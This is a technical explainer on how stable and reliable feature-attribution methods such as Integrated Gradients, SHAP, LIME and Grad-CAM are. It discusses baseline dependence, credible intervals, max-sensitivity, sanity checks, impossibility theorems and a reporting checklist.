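In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model has four features, A to D, and three baselines suit the question. The practitioner has already taken enough samples that no attribution score changes by more than 0.01 between runs.

| | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Second baseline | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.69 |
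| Third baseline | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

The attributions for the first two baselines have a Spearman correlation of 0.8, but their top-2 Jaccard overlap is only 1/3 because the two highest-ranked features are A and B for one baseline and A and C for the other. The first and third baselines rank the features in the same order, so both measures equal 1, even though D's attribution changes sign.

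Only the claims about A hold for all three baselines. A always ranks first, and its score is between 55% and 57% of the sum. The data don't support a general claim that B matters more than C, or that D lowers the output. The practitioner can still report that B ranks second with the first and third baselines, and that C ranks second with the second baseline. Naming the baselines matters for A as well, because a fourth one could give a different result.

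There is no agreed threshold for calling an attribution stable. Méloux and colleagues' tentative value of 0.8 applies to the Jaccard index between circuits. A cutoff of 0.8 for Spearman correlation would accept all three pairs in this example, despite the changes in B, C and D. Checking each claim separately avoids the need for a general threshold.

### Intervals for LIME and SHAP scores

Repeating a method many times can be slow. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate the sampling error from a single run. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, describe the model's output on an altered copy $z$ as a linear fit plus an error:

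$$f(z) = \phi^\top z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right).$$

Here $\phi$ holds the scores, and $\pi(z)$ is the weight that LIME or Kernel SHAP gives the copy. The model allows larger errors for copies with less weight. Bayesian regression then gives a probability distribution for each score. The mean is the ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP score, and the middle 95% is called a credible interval. (BayLIME, despite its similar name, is a different method.)

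For one person in COMPAS, a data set on reoffending, the intervals for feature importance overlapped when they were computed from 100 altered copies of the person's record, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 copies, the intervals were narrower, and being female was clearly the most important feature.

The method can also estimate how many more copies a user needs. After a first batch of $S$ copies, the estimate for a 95% interval is

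$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S,$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted squared error of the linear fit, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight and $W$ is the desired margin on either side of the score. (Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but the formula treats it as half the width.) Suppose $s^2$ is 0.01, $\bar\pi$ is 0.5 and the first batch had 200 copies. A margin of 0.02 then takes about 570 more copies, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 2,870. For images of the digit 4, the estimates at the stricter levels of certainty ranged from 200 to 20,000, so no single default would suit every image.

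Slack and colleagues compared 95% intervals from 100 copies with scores from 10,000 copies. Depending on the data, BayesLIME's intervals contained those scores 91% to 97% of the time, and BayesSHAP's 88% to 98%. The 10,000-copy scores came from the same method, with the same kernel and way of removing features, so the test measures only sampling error.

In the invented example, the interval for B might be 0.23 to 0.27 with the first baseline and 0.03 to 0.07 with the second. Both intervals can be correct, but a user who computed only one would not learn from it that the attribution depends on the baseline.

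The intervals can also be too narrow, because the formula assumes that the misfit depends only on a copy's weight. In the earlier wide fit to $x^3 - x$ with 1,000 samples, the misfit is largest far from zero, where samples also have the most influence on the slope. The typical sampling error was 0.2, but the formula gives a margin of about 0.15, so only about half of such "95%" intervals would contain the exact slope of 2. Running the method with a few different seeds would reveal the larger error.

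### Small changes to the input

Another check keeps the settings fixed and changes the input slightly. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the attribution $\phi$ for any input $y$ within a distance $r$ of the original:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(\phi, x, r) = \max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r} \lVert \phi(y) - \phi(x) \rVert .$$

In practice, a program draws random inputs within that distance and keeps the largest change it finds. Sampling can miss a worse case, so the result is a lower bound. A related measure, local Lipschitz continuity, divides the change in the attribution by the change in the input. That ratio can grow without limit in a ReLU network, whose gradient may jump between two almost identical inputs.

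On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced the max-sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and that of IG from 0.77 to 0.22. But on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the max-sensitivity of gradients multiplied by the input stayed at 1.15 with SmoothGrad.

Like other tests that change only the input, max-sensitivity doesn't show whether the baseline matters. For the lender's model, $2x_1 + 5x_2 + 1$, IG has a max-sensitivity of $5r$ with any fixed baseline.

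The result also depends on the radius $r$. Captum uses a radius of 0.02 by default, while Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, has a default noise bound of 0.2 and draws 200 samples. For IG on the lender's model, increasing the radius tenfold also increases the max-sensitivity tenfold. A reported value is hard to interpret without the radius and the scaling of the scores.

### Counting only unchanged predictions

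If a small change to the input makes a classifier switch from "wolf" to "husky", its attribution should change too. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) therefore count only input changes that leave the top class the same. Their benchmark, published in April 2026, tests IG, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME on four image classifiers and three data sets. GradientSHAP is a sampling version of IG. Grad-CAM uses a network's last convolutional layer to make a coarse map, then enlarges it to the size of the image.

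They made five changes to each image. The table shows how often the top class stayed the same, both on average across models and data sets and for the most favourable combination.

| Change | Average kept | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 30.9% | 88.1% |
| Shift by 20 pixels | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Brightness increased by half | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 34.5% | 94.4% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 1.0% | 11.7% |

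Without the filter, most comparisons would have been between explanations of different predictions. For the pairs that passed it, the benchmark averages three measures: SSIM, Spearman correlation and the overlap between the 100 highest-scoring values. These are the results for ImageNet:

| Method | SSIM | Spearman | Top-100 overlap | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
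| IG | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The Spearman column here uses the usual scale from −1 to 1. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which turns IG's 0.21 into 0.60 and makes a weak correlation look moderate. Grad-CAM had the highest combined score for every classifier on every data set.

Grad-CAM's coarse map gives it an advantage. The map typically has 7 × 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, so a 20-pixel shift is smaller than one cell. LIME's low score may partly reflect sampling noise, which also changed its maps considerably in the SAM study.

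Rotated images had less stable attributions than noisy ones, but this may partly reflect how the benchmark compared the maps. When a dog moves in the picture, a correct map should move with it. The benchmark's description doesn't mention rotating or shifting the second map back before comparing it with the first, so a correct map may get a lower stability score because it moved with the dog.

The published figures also conflict, so their exact values are uncertain. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report that 63.3% of predictions on ImageNet stayed the same on average, but the highest values in the first table average only 40.8%. They also state that every test condition kept at least 553 pairs, but 0.6% of the largest data set, which has 40,000 images, is only 240.

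The filter is still useful. A practitioner can apply realistic changes to the input, discard those that alter the prediction, report how many remain, and realign the maps before comparing them. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that requiring the same top class may not be strict enough. If the probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and "dog" is still first, IG's scores must add up to a smaller total, so some of the change in the scores is correct.

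### Stable maps that ignore the model

An attribution can be stable without depending on the model. An edge detector, for example, draws the same outline of a dog for every classifier. It would pass the checks on settings because it has no random seed or baseline, but its output contains no information about any model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses edge detectors for comparison and proposes two tests to find methods that behave like them.

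The model-randomization test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. The data-randomization test trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of the original network.

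Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight randomization test. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM and produced almost the same maps even when all the weights were random.

The result for IG depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the rank correlation of absolute scores was still high. But the rank correlation of signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern when they randomized only the last layer of ResNet-50. The correlation between the IG maps was 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without.

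Part of the similarity comes from pixels that match the baseline. With a black baseline, the black background of a handwritten digit scores zero in both a trained and a random network, so the two maps agree on most pixels. Practitioners should therefore run this test on signed scores as well as on the absolute values they plan to display.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed too on specially designed tasks, such as images with two objects of which only one determines the label. It therefore makes sense to run the test on the actual model and data instead of relying on a published list of methods that pass. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model, not that it describes the model correctly.

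### Stable scores that answer the wrong question

An attribution score can depend on the model and stay stable across several baselines but still mislead. Suppose one lender's model awards 2 points per thousand of monthly income. A second lender's model does the same up to 3 thousand, then rises to 10 points at 3.5 thousand and loses 4 points per thousand after that. Both models give 8 points at an income of 4 thousand.

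| Baseline income | Score for income, first model | Score for income, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

With only one feature, IG and SHAP must return these scores to satisfy completeness. The scores have no estimation error, and income's score is positive with every baseline. But earning slightly more would help the applicant with the first lender and hurt her with the second.

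Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including IG and SHAP. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

Suppose a user looks only at the attribution to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases near the input. By the theorem, the user's guaranteed success rates on models whose output rises and on models whose output falls add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the model elsewhere to give the feature any desired attribution score.

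The theorem assumes that the model is flexible enough to behave this way, so it applies to neural networks but not to linear models. It also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. It describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are usually wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues also state that, for the curves $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the score's sign disagrees with that of the slope at $x = 1$ for between 25% and 50% of the curves. This holds only if the baseline values average zero, a condition missing from the stated result. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.87, the signs disagree for only about 1% of the curves. A baseline close to the input can therefore be much more reliable for a local question, such as the sign of the slope at that input.

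Their experiments used neural networks on five tabular data sets and three image collections. They used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and, in a second task, whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and IG did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

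Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. The applicant can compare the lender's score at 4 thousand with the score at 4.1 thousand. This takes many more runs when several features can change together. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model reacts to small changes in ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach a success rate above 90%.

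Retraining the model can also change an attribution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if features are collinear, meaning that one can be predicted from the others by a linear formula. The proof relies on equally good models that use different features. For example, the lender's payslip and tax return always match, so one training run may produce a model that uses the payslip and another a model that uses the tax return. A ranking that stays the same for both models misdescribes at least one of them. Someone making a claim about the data should therefore retrain the model a few times, but someone explaining one particular model doesn't need to.

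### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 checklist has ten items. The last column of the table summarises their example report, which covers IG on the image classifier ResNet-50.

| | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and the output explained | ResNet-50, logit of the predicted class |
| 2 | Features and how the scores are displayed | single pixels |
| 3 | Baseline or background data | photograph blurred by 30 pixels |
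| 4 | Removal rule or perturbation range | single baseline |
| 5 | Path or sampling scheme | straight line, 200 steps |
| 6 | Mathematical properties that hold | completeness, linearity and others |
| 7 | Estimation error and random seeds | error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps |
| 8 | Result of a randomization test | passed |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Insertion 0.74, max-sensitivity 0.18 at radius 0.02 |
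| 10 | Known problems that may apply | saturation, off-distribution images on the path |

Someone with this information could recompute the attribution. But the checklist doesn't require a second baseline, and max-sensitivity changes only the input, so a report could cover all ten items without showing whether its main claim depends on the blur. The report should also list the other settings tried and the claims that held under all of them.

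Item 7 is easy to get wrong. Another of Sarpong and Commey's examples uses TreeSHAP, which computes exact SHAP values for decision trees, with 1,000 reference samples from the training data and no reported sampling error. The values are exact for those 1,000 rows, but if the training set is larger, a different sample would give slightly different values.

### Checks in current software

Captum and SHAP include some of these checks. Captum can compute max-sensitivity and infidelity. Its infidelity function, described in *Metrics*, uses only 10 random changes per input by default. The result is an estimate, so users should increase that number until the result settles. SHAP can check whether the scores from its tree and deep-network explainers add up to the model's output.

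Quantus has the widest range of tests. Its notebook *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb* lists six categories, including faithfulness, robustness and randomization. The robustness tests include max-sensitivity and an estimate of local Lipschitz continuity. Max-sensitivity in both Captum and Quantus changes the input but keeps the baseline fixed, so users have to write their own loop over baselines and compare the resulting scores for each claim.
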